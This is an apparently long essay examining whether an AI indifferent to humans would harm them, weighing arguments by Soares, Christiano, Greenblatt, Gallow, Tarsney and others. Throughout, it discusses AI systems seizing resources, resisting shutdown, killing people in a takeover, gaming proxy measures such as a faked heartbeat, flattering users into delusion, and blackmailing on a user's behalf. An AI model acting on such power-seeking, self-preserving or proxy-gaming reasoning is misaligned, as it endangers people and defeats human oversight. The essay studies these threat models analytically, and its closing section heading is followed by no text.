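Another of Taylor's readers wrote that no human chose to feel hunger, any more than a Sidewinder missile chose to seek heat. A sensor in the missile's nose tracks a hot engine and measures how fast the direction to it is changing. The missile turns the same way, typically three to five times as fast, until the direction stops changing. This puts it on a collision course, because two objects that get closer while each stays in the same direction from the other will collide. If the target's pilot swerves,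 the direction changes again and the missile turns to follow. The missile can hit the aircraft this way without feeling anything.

Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves. Boden accused him of begging the question by assuming that they could have goals in the sense that involves caring. But his definition of an agent doesn't mention caring, so although his argument may fail for other reasons, it doesn't require AI systems to feel concern. Boden came close to granting this when she told the British Academy Review in autumn 2018 that robots "don't want anything" but, while solving our problems, "might come up with solutions which don't suit us".

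Heylighen gives the example of an AI that might help a user who is about to lose their job by digging up incriminating evidence about the boss and using it for blackmail. The AI would be pursuing the user's goal and would need no ambitions of its own. Heylighen expects training to prevent such obvious cases, but he regards unintended harm of this kind as the real alignment problem. He also reports that some people have developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions. The chatbots had learned to please their users, which didn't require any desire to harm them.

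Harvey and Boden may well be right that blame for what a tool does belongs to the people who make or use it, but a tool can do harm without being to blame. Decades after a war, a landmine can still kill a farmer whom nobody was aiming at.

Felt concern could still affect how well a machine serves people. A heat-seeking missile will chase a flare, a burning decoy, if the flare looks enough like an engine. Somebody who wanted to bring down the aircraft would notice the trick and look for the aircraft again. The mathematician David Spivak builds his account of care around this sort of difference in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). He imagines a computer that has to look after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It could meet that requirement by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A nurse who cared would hear what the computer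 had done and rush to check on the patient. For Spivak, caring about something means staying answerable to its actual condition, even when that requires giving up a measurement or revising a goal.

A machine without care might settle for a stand-in objective, such as a measure of how a patient is doing, even when the measure no longer tracks the person. This is a better reason to distrust such a machine than the fear that it would turn against us. Concern for others is one of the main things that keeps people from being satisfied with the stand-in. But a nurse protects the patient by checking whether the measure still tracks the person, and a machine might be able to do that too.

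Spivak bets that people will one day build machines that care, which he calls "careputers". In his example, an AI takes responsibility for the servers it runs on. Damage to the servers would have to bother it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered, so that it didn't just learn to ignore the signal. He says he doesn't know how to specify this. If engineers managed something similar for patients, the patients would be equally well looked after whether the machine was really bothered or only had a signal with the same effects.

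### Stones, chess engines and planners

"Indifferent to us" means different things when people say it of stones, chess engines and planning systems. The path of a boulder rolling towards a tent depends only on the slope and whatever is in the way. Moving the tent will help, but nobody can change the boulder's priorities, because it has no ranking of outcomes that could leave people out.

A chess engine ranks outcomes, but all of them are positions on a board. Its calculations don't include people, so it wouldn't factor in a spectator having a heart attack. Its only actions are chess moves, so it couldn't cause a heart attack either, unless someone connected those moves to something dangerous.

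An AI planner that manages a river or a power grid may include people in its model of the world, and its actions affect them. But it chooses between outcomes without giving any weight to which is better for them, and this is the kind of indifference that people fear.

Boden's phrase about systems "for which nothing matters" could describe any of the three. Taken literally, it would mean that the utility function *u* gives every possible outcome the same number, so the agent has no reason to choose one action over another. The river planner in the earlier example does have a reason to take the town's drinking water, because doing so raises its score slightly. Outcomes matter to it in this thin sense, and so it cuts off the town whether or not it feels any satisfaction at the size of the harvest.

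*AI's Indifferent Intelligence* uses "indifferent" to describe systems like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which can find the most efficient means to its end but can't ask whether the end is worth pursuing. Such a machine is dangerous because it pursues that end while being indifferent to other things. An AI's lack of feeling therefore doesn't mean it will leave us alone, since even objects without goals can harm people, and an AI may also plan and act in pursuit of one.

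### Other sources of goals

Evolution didn't give the planner a goal, but engineers can install one directly, as they do in a missile, and training can produce goals too. Heylighen himself, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, compares reinforcement learning to evolution, since in both, successful responses become more common and unsuccessful ones die out. He expects the training of AI systems to select for usefulness. More exactly, it selects for whatever earns a good score, which is usually but not always what the developers wanted. A tendency produced by training can persist without helping the model survive, because training didn't reward the model's survival.

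Even people can have goals far removed from the needs they grew out of. Hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause, and some die. Their goal works against the need to eat, the most basic on Maslow's list, though Boden could say, perhaps rightly, that the cause matters to them because they need respect or belonging. If evolved drives can produce aims that have so little to do with staying alive, a goal's origin tells us little about what it will lead someone to do. It is hard to see why only goals that come from such drives should count.

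A defender of the argument from life can accept all this and still say that a goal from training isn't really the machine's own. That may matter when deciding whom to punish or whether the machine deserves sympathy. It matters less to someone the machine could harm, who needs to know how persistently it will pursue the goal and what would make it stop.

### What a body would add

If engineers built a machine with needs and feelings, perhaps by giving it a vulnerable body, as some researchers have proposed, it would have a stake in what happens, but first in what happens to itself. In a letter, Jonas calls an organism's interest in its own life "by constitution egoistic". Heylighen thinks that natural selection promotes selfishness and leads animals to see others first as rivals, and he traces pecking orders, coups and wars to the same source. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, has a body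 that can starve or freeze, yet it pushes its foster parents' eggs out of the nest.

*AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes the writer Blake Elias, who thinks machines that can care might not care about the same things as we do, so it is less obvious than it may seem that people should build them. Such machines might stop pretending to care about our requests and turn out not to care about us either. Spivak also distinguishes care from goodness, pointing out that Hitler cared about a Germany without Jews.

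Evolution has produced concern for others as well. Mammals feed and defend their young, and people send money to strangers after an earthquake. Stewart is right that in humans this concern is partly physical, since news of a child's death can make a person feel sick. But a bacterium keeps itself alive without any concern for others. That concern required further mechanisms, which evolved in animals that did better by looking after their offspring or companions. A machine that was merely vulnerable would lack those mechanisms unless somebody added them.

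A machine doesn't need a body to give weight to living things. If it gave the ants as much weight as the builder who was fond of them did, it would also curve the driveway around their nest. It would feel nothing for the ants, but it would keep sparing them until the drawbacks of the detour outweighed the value it placed on them. Having a body and drives doesn't guarantee that a builder will give ants this weight, since the indifferent builder had both, along with a working nervous system, and still laid the driveway straight through the nest.

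A machine without a body is therefore not necessarily indifferent to life. If Jonas and Heylighen are right, it feels nothing for the people it helps or harms, so some people would deny that it cares about them. But how it treats them depends on what its objective gives weight to, and on whether it detects when its measure of their welfare is no longer accurate.

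## Why indifference could be enough to cause harm

Soares's 2023 blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would kill everyone if it gave people no weight at all and was powerful enough to do whatever it liked with the Earth. Many people expect such a system to leave us alone, because it would have no reason to set out to hurt anyone.

### The argument from total indifference

Soares argues that more energy and matter would usually help an AI do whatever it is trying to do faster or on a larger scale. Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat them, and people also depend on resources that an AI could use. For example, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would freeze the Earth by blocking sunlight, even if it did nothing to people directly.

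People might also be a nuisance to a superintelligence because, having built one, they could build another that might compete with it. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first to kill people than to monitor them all well enough to stop them.

An indifferent AI has no reason to forgo these gains. Soares argues that it would take the biosphere's energy as long as there was more of it than the AI needed to collect it. Some people object that the biosphere holds so little energy compared with the Sun that the AI wouldn't bother with it, but Soares answers that the AI can take both. Similarly, the indifferent builder who drove through the anthill to save £300 would have done it to save a penny.

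Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, one of which might contain all the humans. The agent acts in every region, spending resources and sometimes gaining them, and its utility is the sum

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the state in which region *i* ends up. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term has the same value in every state.

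Suppose a plan leaves such a region alone. The agent may be able to do something there that uses only spare resources, returns all of them and produces extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". Adding it to the plan can't lower the agent's score, because the score doesn't depend on that region and the other regions still get everything they had before. If the extra resources are useful elsewhere, the score rises.

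The proof is simple, and the model contains only one agent, so nobody can fight back or bargain. Soares's argument has the same limits. It assumes that the AI always has a use for more, and that people can neither stop it nor offer it anything better than what it could take. It also assumes that the AI is indifferent. Soares says several times in the comments that he did not try to show this in the post.

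### What the Earth is worth to an AI

By the time sunlight has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

With *R* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that collected all the Sun's light except what falls on the Earth would give up only that fraction.

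Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, some 450 billion of it in plants. That is 1.1 kg of carbon per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 2.2 kg of dry matter, which would release roughly 39 megajoules when burned. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre, nights included, or 16 megajoules a day. Burning the biosphere would therefore yield about 2.4 times a day's sunlight for the planet as a whole, and about 7 times for land, where nearly all the plants are. Soares's figure is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

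Burning every living thing on Earth would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 millionths of a second.

In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth by killing humans. Most of this gain would come from saving time. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

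A rough calculation supports his range. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that left today at almost the speed of light could only reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years. If it left a year later, that limit would be about one light-year closer, which would cut the volume it could reach by 3 parts in 16 billion. A month's delay would cut the volume by about one part in 64 billion.

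These fractions apply to a patient AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get. For an AI that wants solid building material nearby, the Earth matters more, because it makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An impatient AI would care most about what it could use this year, nearly all of which is on Earth. Christiano mentions both impatience and a wish to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre as reasons an AI might kill people.

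Christiano's estimate doesn't refute Soares's argument about a completely indifferent AI, because a trillionth more is still a gain. But modest losses from fighting people could easily outweigh a gain that small, as could a modest benefit from keeping them or, as Christiano stresses, a very slight concern for them.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Soares's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would share some of the same means. Omohundro called these means "drives". His list includes protecting oneself, acquiring resources, improving oneself and protecting one's utility function from being altered. Bostrom's list is similar but has better technology as a separate item.

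In his definition, Bostrom says that certain things would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several philosophers have recently questioned this inference. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be making a mistake if it stopped to acquire resources on the way.

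In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal means. For instance, if a robot is already 99.99% certain to finish the laundry, it is unclear whether a second power station would promote that goal in a sense that would lead the robot to build one.

### Predicting an agent with random goals

To test instrumental convergence, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents this ignorance by giving every possible world a random score for how much Sia wants it, with no world favoured in advance. He then asks which of Sia's choices we could predict.

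If Sia has only two options, we can't predict which she will choose. She might go on calculating the digits of π, or she might stop to reuse the atoms in our bodies. The two choices lead to different worlds, and random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that leave her more options later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

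The bias towards later choices is easy to see in a game where Sia is offered one of five prizes each day and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize will be her favourite only one time in five, so she will turn it down four times in five. Gallow argues that this apparent preference for power differs from a preference for survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which brings the same choice again if she lives. Playing opens up more possible futures, so an agent that commits itself to a plan at the start is much more likely to play. But this result depends on the safe option ending the game. In most real situations, staying alive leaves an agent with more choices, so the example is weak evidence that a real AI would be careless of its survival.

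*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a conclusion more favourable to Bostrom. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, as money or computing power roughly does, any agent with preferences will choose it. Survival fits this account because a dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could usually also get by doing nothing.

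Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because Gallow allows Sia to care about what she does as well as how things turn out. For example, she might dislike interrupting her calculations. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, though Tarsney recognises that a real agent might be averse to seeking power.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and the other three are equally likely. In position B, it can give one outcome of its choice a probability of a half, and the other three have a probability of a sixth each. An agent that likes every outcome but one is certain to be satisfied in A, but has only a five in six chance in B. An agent that likes just one outcome has a one in three chance of getting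 it in A and a one in two chance in B. We can't say which position an agent would prefer unless we know something about its goals.

This matters less when one of the options is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome. No position can be better than that for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Whether it would risk failure to get there depends on how good its present prospects are. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.4, it should try whenever the chance of success is above 40%, but if they are worth 0.99, the chance would have to be above 99%.

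Tarsney concludes that we can learn a good deal from instrumental convergence about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, but perhaps little about agents in a world where many others can resist them. The AI in Soares's post is the first kind of agent. Gallow thinks random desires give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe, but Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be plenty to worry about.

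### From wanting power to causing a catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people who predict catastrophe have to show that AI systems would pursue enough power to ruin everyone else, not just some power. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that agents have several goals, so anyone who predicts that they will resist being switched off has to explain how they weigh those goals against each other.

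Thorstad's objection works well against predictions about AI in general. It works less well against Soares's argument, because a totally indifferent AI would lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. To use it against Soares, a critic has to show that real AI systems would have such scruples.

Thorstad also criticises the best-known theorem on the subject, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Their agent moves between states, each with a reward. Being switched off is a state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives it access to several states. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, staying on is the better choice in at least as many arrangements as switching off is, because the highest reward is more likely to be in the larger group of states.

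In reply, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave. The agent might count sheep in one state and different sheep in the next. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours going there over staying in the world. A sensible agent would probably treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same and not be tempted. But then the number of states an option contains is a poor guide to whether an agent will choose it, and the theorem depends on that number.

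One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents fight over power when they want incompatible things and won't give way. Soares imagines this kind of conflict between an AI and the people living on the materials it wants to build with.

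### Killing people on purpose and as a side effect

An indifferent AI could cause deaths in two ways. It might kill people deliberately because they were a threat or were made of something useful. Or it might make the Earth unlivable while doing something else, as the river planner did to the town. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

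AI systems indifferent to humans could harm them through waste heat alone. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can only lose by radiating it into space. In the simplest model, the planet's temperature in kelvins is proportional to the fourth root of the power it radiates. The Earth now absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and its surface averages about 288 K, or 15°C. If fusion reactors or some other new source added 30% to that power, the average would rise to 288 × 1.3^(1/4), or about 308 K. This warming of nearly 20°C would make much of the world too hot for people to survive outdoors, even without counting any effect on clouds or ice.

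That extra 36,000 terawatts is about 1,800 times what people use today, or just under eleven doublings. If energy use grew by 2% a year, reaching that level would take nearly 400 years, but an AI-run industry that doubled every month would reach it in less than a year. Pollution could come sooner, since factories wouldn't need filters if nobody had to breathe the air near them.

Different defences could work against each danger. An AI that killed only those who threatened it might spare a population that had given up its computers, but giving them up would not reduce the heat. Sealed, cooled shelters could keep people alive on a hot planet, unless the AI regarded the people inside as a threat. Side effects also depend on the scale of an AI's activity. A single indifferent AI running a factory would pollute about as much as a careless company, and existing regulators might be able to deal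 with it.

### Leaving for space

Many people think a powerful AI would go where the resources are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave us alone.

An AI would need less energy to leave Earth than one might expect. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. Lifting a million tonnes of equipment, enough for a large factory, would take about as much energy as the world now uses in an hour, if none were wasted. An AI could therefore start building in space long before its industry on Earth grew big enough to overheat the planet. It would also have constant sunlight there and no people in the way.

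An AI that left for space might not leave the Earth alone, because it could send a copy to the asteroids and keep another running here. The copy that stayed would have the same reasons to use the Earth as before, unless something made the Earth not worth the effort. The copy that left might also come back for more material, or start collecting sunlight on the Earth's side of the Sun. Leaving would make people safer mainly by reducing what the AI stood to gain here.

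### Avoidance and truces

Conflicts of interest often end in something milder than extermination. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among grazing monkeys called geladas and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents in the geladas' company. Rival gangs divide up a city because a fight to the finish would do both of them too much harm. Greater ability makes killing easier, but it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier, so it isn't obvious that a more capable party will choose to kill.

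These examples show that an indifferent or even hostile neighbour is often survivable. They are less useful for estimating how often, because the species that didn't survive are no longer around to be counted. The peaceful outcomes also depend on particular conditions. A gang keeps a truce because the other side can hurt it. The same threat would restrain an AI that could lose a war with humanity, but not the AI that Soares describes.

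Two groups can also avoid each other only if there is enough room for both. Swimmers can stay away from jellyfish because neither takes up much of the sea, but a rainforest beetle can't avoid a cattle ranch that replaces the forest. People and an AI-run industry could share the Earth while the industry stayed small. Once it needed most of the land or changed the climate, it could harm people even if the AIs running it paid them no attention.

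### Trade, usefulness and curiosity

An AI might keep people alive because they were useful to it. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does comparatively well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite J. Storrs Hall, who argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to get such gains.

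Ricardo's argument for trade assumes that each country keeps its own land. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while this brings it more than taking the other side's resources would. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would produce about 74 kilowatts on average if they turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. That would power about 3,700 machines as efficient as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Present hardware is far less efficient, but if it ever came close, almost anyone's work would be worth less to an indifferent AI than the cropland that feeds them.

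Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars could do their work. Those that remain are mostly there because people like them. He expects an AI to stop trading with us when it can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

An AI that depended on human miners, electricians and chip-factory workers would be foolish to kill them, so their usefulness would protect them. As with Butler's machines, this protection would last only until the AI could replace them, and an AI that foresaw its dependence on people would have a reason to end that dependence.

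An AI might also keep humans out of curiosity, since we are the only known example of a civilisation that built an AI. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could learn about the world without feeling anything like curiosity, just as a chess program wins without dedication. They add that if it did want interesting minds to study, it could probably make ones that interested it more, and if it valued us as history, it might keep preserved brains or a digital record instead of living people.

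The claim that an AI could find something more interesting than humans is a guess about a kind of mind nobody has observed. An AI curious about humans might not be satisfied by a substitute, just as a historian who wants to know about ancient Rome can't learn about it by founding a new city. But research doesn't require its subjects to flourish. Even an AI fascinated by humans might need only a few thousand of them, and it would decide how they lived.

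Yudkowsky and Soares think people would most plausibly go on living if an AI that had recorded humanity one day met aliens who wanted to buy a copy. The aliens might then run digital versions of us for their own purposes, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider a happy ending.

### An endless list of obstacles

Heylighen objects that no agent could carry out the plans that Soares and others fear. An AI determined to remove everything that might interfere with its paperclips would have to list hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and every human alive, and find the best way to deal with each. The solutions would also interfere with each other. For instance, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites brings rust.

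This stems from what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant to a decision. Heylighen illustrates it with chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than a chessboard.

Yet chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades. They search only a small part of the possible sequences of moves and use approximate rules to judge the positions they reach. Heylighen acknowledges that such shortcuts prevent an explosion of possibilities, and says that LLMs avoid it by considering only the next few plausible steps. The shortcuts need values to guide them, but a chess program can win with values that concern only chess.

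An AI could do great harm without a complete list of the obstacles to its goal. Farmers have drained marshes and cleared forests without listing every obstacle to growing wheat. They dealt with the biggest ones first, and whatever lived there lost its home. Heylighen is right that no agent could ever remove every obstacle, but this may make resources more attractive to an AI. People who can't foresee what will go wrong next year save money, and an AI in the same position might stockpile energy and spare parts.

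Heylighen's better reason for optimism is that intelligent creatures have many values that check one another. For example, a hungry person eats freely until they remember that they want to lose weight. An AI with many values might likewise stop well short of turning everything into paperclips. But this would protect people only if at least one of those values concerned people or led the AI to leave enough of the world alone. An AI that balanced making paperclips against making staplers could still use our farmland for both.

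### When several AI systems compete

In his reply to Soares, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he thinks they would more likely die because AI systems were fighting each other than because a single indifferent AI wanted their resources.

An AI system gives up more by sparing people when it has competitors. Suppose two AI systems are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. If one of them takes an extra month to keep the Earth livable, it will have half as much as its rival from then on. Its share of the total drops from a half to a third, a loss of one sixth of the total. By the earlier calculation, an AI with no competitors would lose one part in 64 billion from the same delay.

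Christiano's other main worry is AI systems that are only just strong enough to take over. Such a system might threaten people and carry out the threats to make others back down, or kill people because it had no other way to be sure it was safe. A much stronger AI could contain people using very little of what it had. One commenter suggested that several superintelligent guards for each person would take far less than a trillionth of its resources. At 10 kilowatts per person, guarding everyone alive would take about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. People might therefore be in more danger from an AI they had some chance of defeating than from a much stronger one.

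Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead. Other commenters thought several systems could coexist, but that this might not help us. The systems could divide up the world and leave humanity out of the negotiations. One commenter compared the systems to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they took over other people's countries. People with AI tools might have enough bargaining power to be included, particularly if the systems found it as hard to cooperate with each other as with us.

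## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

An AI might care about people very slightly, giving them a billionth of the weight it gives its main project. Christiano thinks this could be enough to keep people alive, because a very powerful AI would give up very little by sparing them.

### Christiano's argument from small preferences

Christiano guessed that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. If so, even a tiny preference for sparing them would outweigh the gain from killing them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he told Soares that the dispute depended on whether an AI would care about people a tiny amount, which the post had not discussed.

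A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most people and societies would pay far more than that for goals such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano expects AI systems to have scattered preferences of this kind too, because preferences form in messy ways and few minds end up with simple, coherent ones. An AI would also have interacted with the civilisation that built it, and could come to care about it in many ways. He can see someone putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%. He acknowledges that an AI might instead have a tiny wish for people to die, which would be as decisive as a tiny wish for them to live.

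In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024), Yudkowsky attacked the simpler idea that an AI would spare the Earth just because the solar system is large. He compared the sunlight that reaches the Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is the same proportion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, and that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. Yudkowsky's point was that where Arnault's $77 goes depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his wealth.

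Christiano can accept this, since his argument relies on AIs having some concern for humans as well as on sparing them taking few resources. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had not answered Christiano. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, posted the same month, described the dispute as unresolved.

### Two ways of caring a little

Whether a small preference is enough depends on its form as well as its size. Suppose an AI has *B* units of resources, gives *h* of them to a habitat for humans, and keeps *B* − *h* for its own project. Let *w* measure how much it cares about the habitat. The first units it gives the habitat matter more to it than later ones, so we can write the habitat's value as *w* ln *h*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

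One such AI chooses *h* to maximise

(*B* − *h*) + *w* ln *h*.

Moving one more unit to the habitat lowers the project's value by 1 and raises the habitat's value by about *w*/*h*. The AI keeps moving units until *w*/*h* falls to 1, which happens when *h* = *w*. This amount doesn't depend on the total *B*, because each extra unit adds as much to the project as the first did. If *w* is a billionth, people get a billionth of a unit, whether the AI owns a thousand units or a trillion.

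Another AI maximises

ln(*B* − *h*) + *w* ln *h*.

The AI's project also has diminishing returns, so taking a unit from it reduces its value by only 1/(*B* − *h*). This loss equals the gain from giving the unit to the habitat when *h* = *wB*/(1 + *w*). With *B* at 10¹² and *w* at 10⁻⁹, the habitat gets about 1,000 units, and it would get twice as much if the AI were twice as rich. This AI gives people a fixed share of whatever it has, because the more it owns, the less it loses by giving up each unit.

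If people need one unit to survive, they die under the first AI and have plenty under the second. A billionth doesn't represent the same degree of concern in both formulas, because the first AI weighs people against single units and the second weighs them against percentage changes in its project. But both AIs could truthfully say that they care slightly about humans.

Christiano's argument needs something like the second formula. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), and much of the discussion under the post concerned this assumption. One commenter noted that if preserving the Earth meant giving up a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget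 on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that was. He thinks people have preferences like this, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. A critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share this human insensitivity to scale, arguing that such insensitivity would make it much less capable in general. Greenblatt didn't think it obvious that an advanced mind would care only about how matter ends up arranged, and always in proportion to the amount of matter.

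Another reader of Greenblatt's post tried to describe an AI that would spare people even though its values had no diminishing returns. It loses 1 point for each person it kills, and it gains 1,000 points for a star it can use as it likes but only 10 for a star it gives to humans. If it killed all eight billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, as much as it gains from 8 million stars for its own use. The reader thought it would slow its expansion a little to avoid killing people but give them nothing beyond what they needed. However, if sparing people meant giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would kill them, because it would lose 100 trillion points by sparing them and only 8 billion by killing them.

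The two kinds of AI would also gamble differently. The first would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling its resources and a 49% chance of losing nearly all of them, while the second would refuse it. Developers could look for this difference in much weaker systems, though a system's attitude to small bets might not predict how it would behave with a galaxy at stake.

### Partial alignment and low weight

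Both formulas assume that any resources the AI uses on people will benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website. They distinguish an AI that has all of our values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first would use its thousand units roughly as people would wish, but the second might use them to make something people would hate. Giving the habitat more weight would then only produce more of it.

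Their extreme case is an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could presumably add the missing value too. But the example shows that an AI with 99% of our values wouldn't necessarily give us 99% of what we want.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. Many people want to preserve nature but also dislike suffering, so if they had the power, they might get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetics to animals that larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them in some ways. Soares, posting as So8res, gave Greenblatt the same answer in 2025, adding that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy a weak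 preference about humans.

Even an AI with a preference for "free people getting what they want" could act on it in many ways. It might grant every wish within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and think a real AI would probably never develop such a preference.

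These examples give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that humans would survive. People living under the values of the 2020s might be miserable, but they would be alive. An AI that understood people as well as current models do could also foresee that they would object to most of these arrangements. It would need to care only slightly about those objections to look for something else.

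### Leaving people alone

A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI systems shaped by human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such a system wouldn't need to be fond of humans, and wouldn't want to create them if they didn't exist. It would leave them alone because they already existed, and would do the same for intelligent octopuses. This preference is harder to distort than a wish to improve people's lives, because the AI doesn't have to work out what a good human life is.

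In the 2025 discussion, Greenblatt asked what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet. He doubted that we would do anything the aliens would consider as bad as death. Someone replied with the example of a planet of intelligent creatures whose conventional morality requires them to build a machine that turns everyone, including their children, into paperclips. The creatures would strongly object to interference, but many humans would probably demand it. So even people who generally respect others' wishes make exceptions, and an AI might make different ones.

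The two sides also disagree about how much we can infer about AI systems from humans. Greenblatt argued that people give some weight to the wishes of weaker beings although nobody designed them to, so the trait can't be impossibly rare. He thinks the training companies do for commercial reasons is reasonably likely to produce a little of it. A critic replied that this generalises from a single example, and that minds formed in other circumstances will want other things. The critic added that if Greenblatt were right, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers would only have to strengthen an existing concern.

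The example of humans would be weak evidence about a mind that had developed without contact with them. It is stronger evidence about a system that learned from human writing and was rewarded for treating people considerately. But such a system might have learned only to seem considerate, in which case strengthening that appearance wouldn't help anyone.

Leaving people alone might also not be enough to save them. If an AI's industry overheated the planet, somebody would have to build shelters or slow the industry down. Greenblatt thinks an AI with a very slight concern for people might still boil the oceans but keep people alive in shelters, since preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving its inhabitants.

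### Estimates of how many people would die

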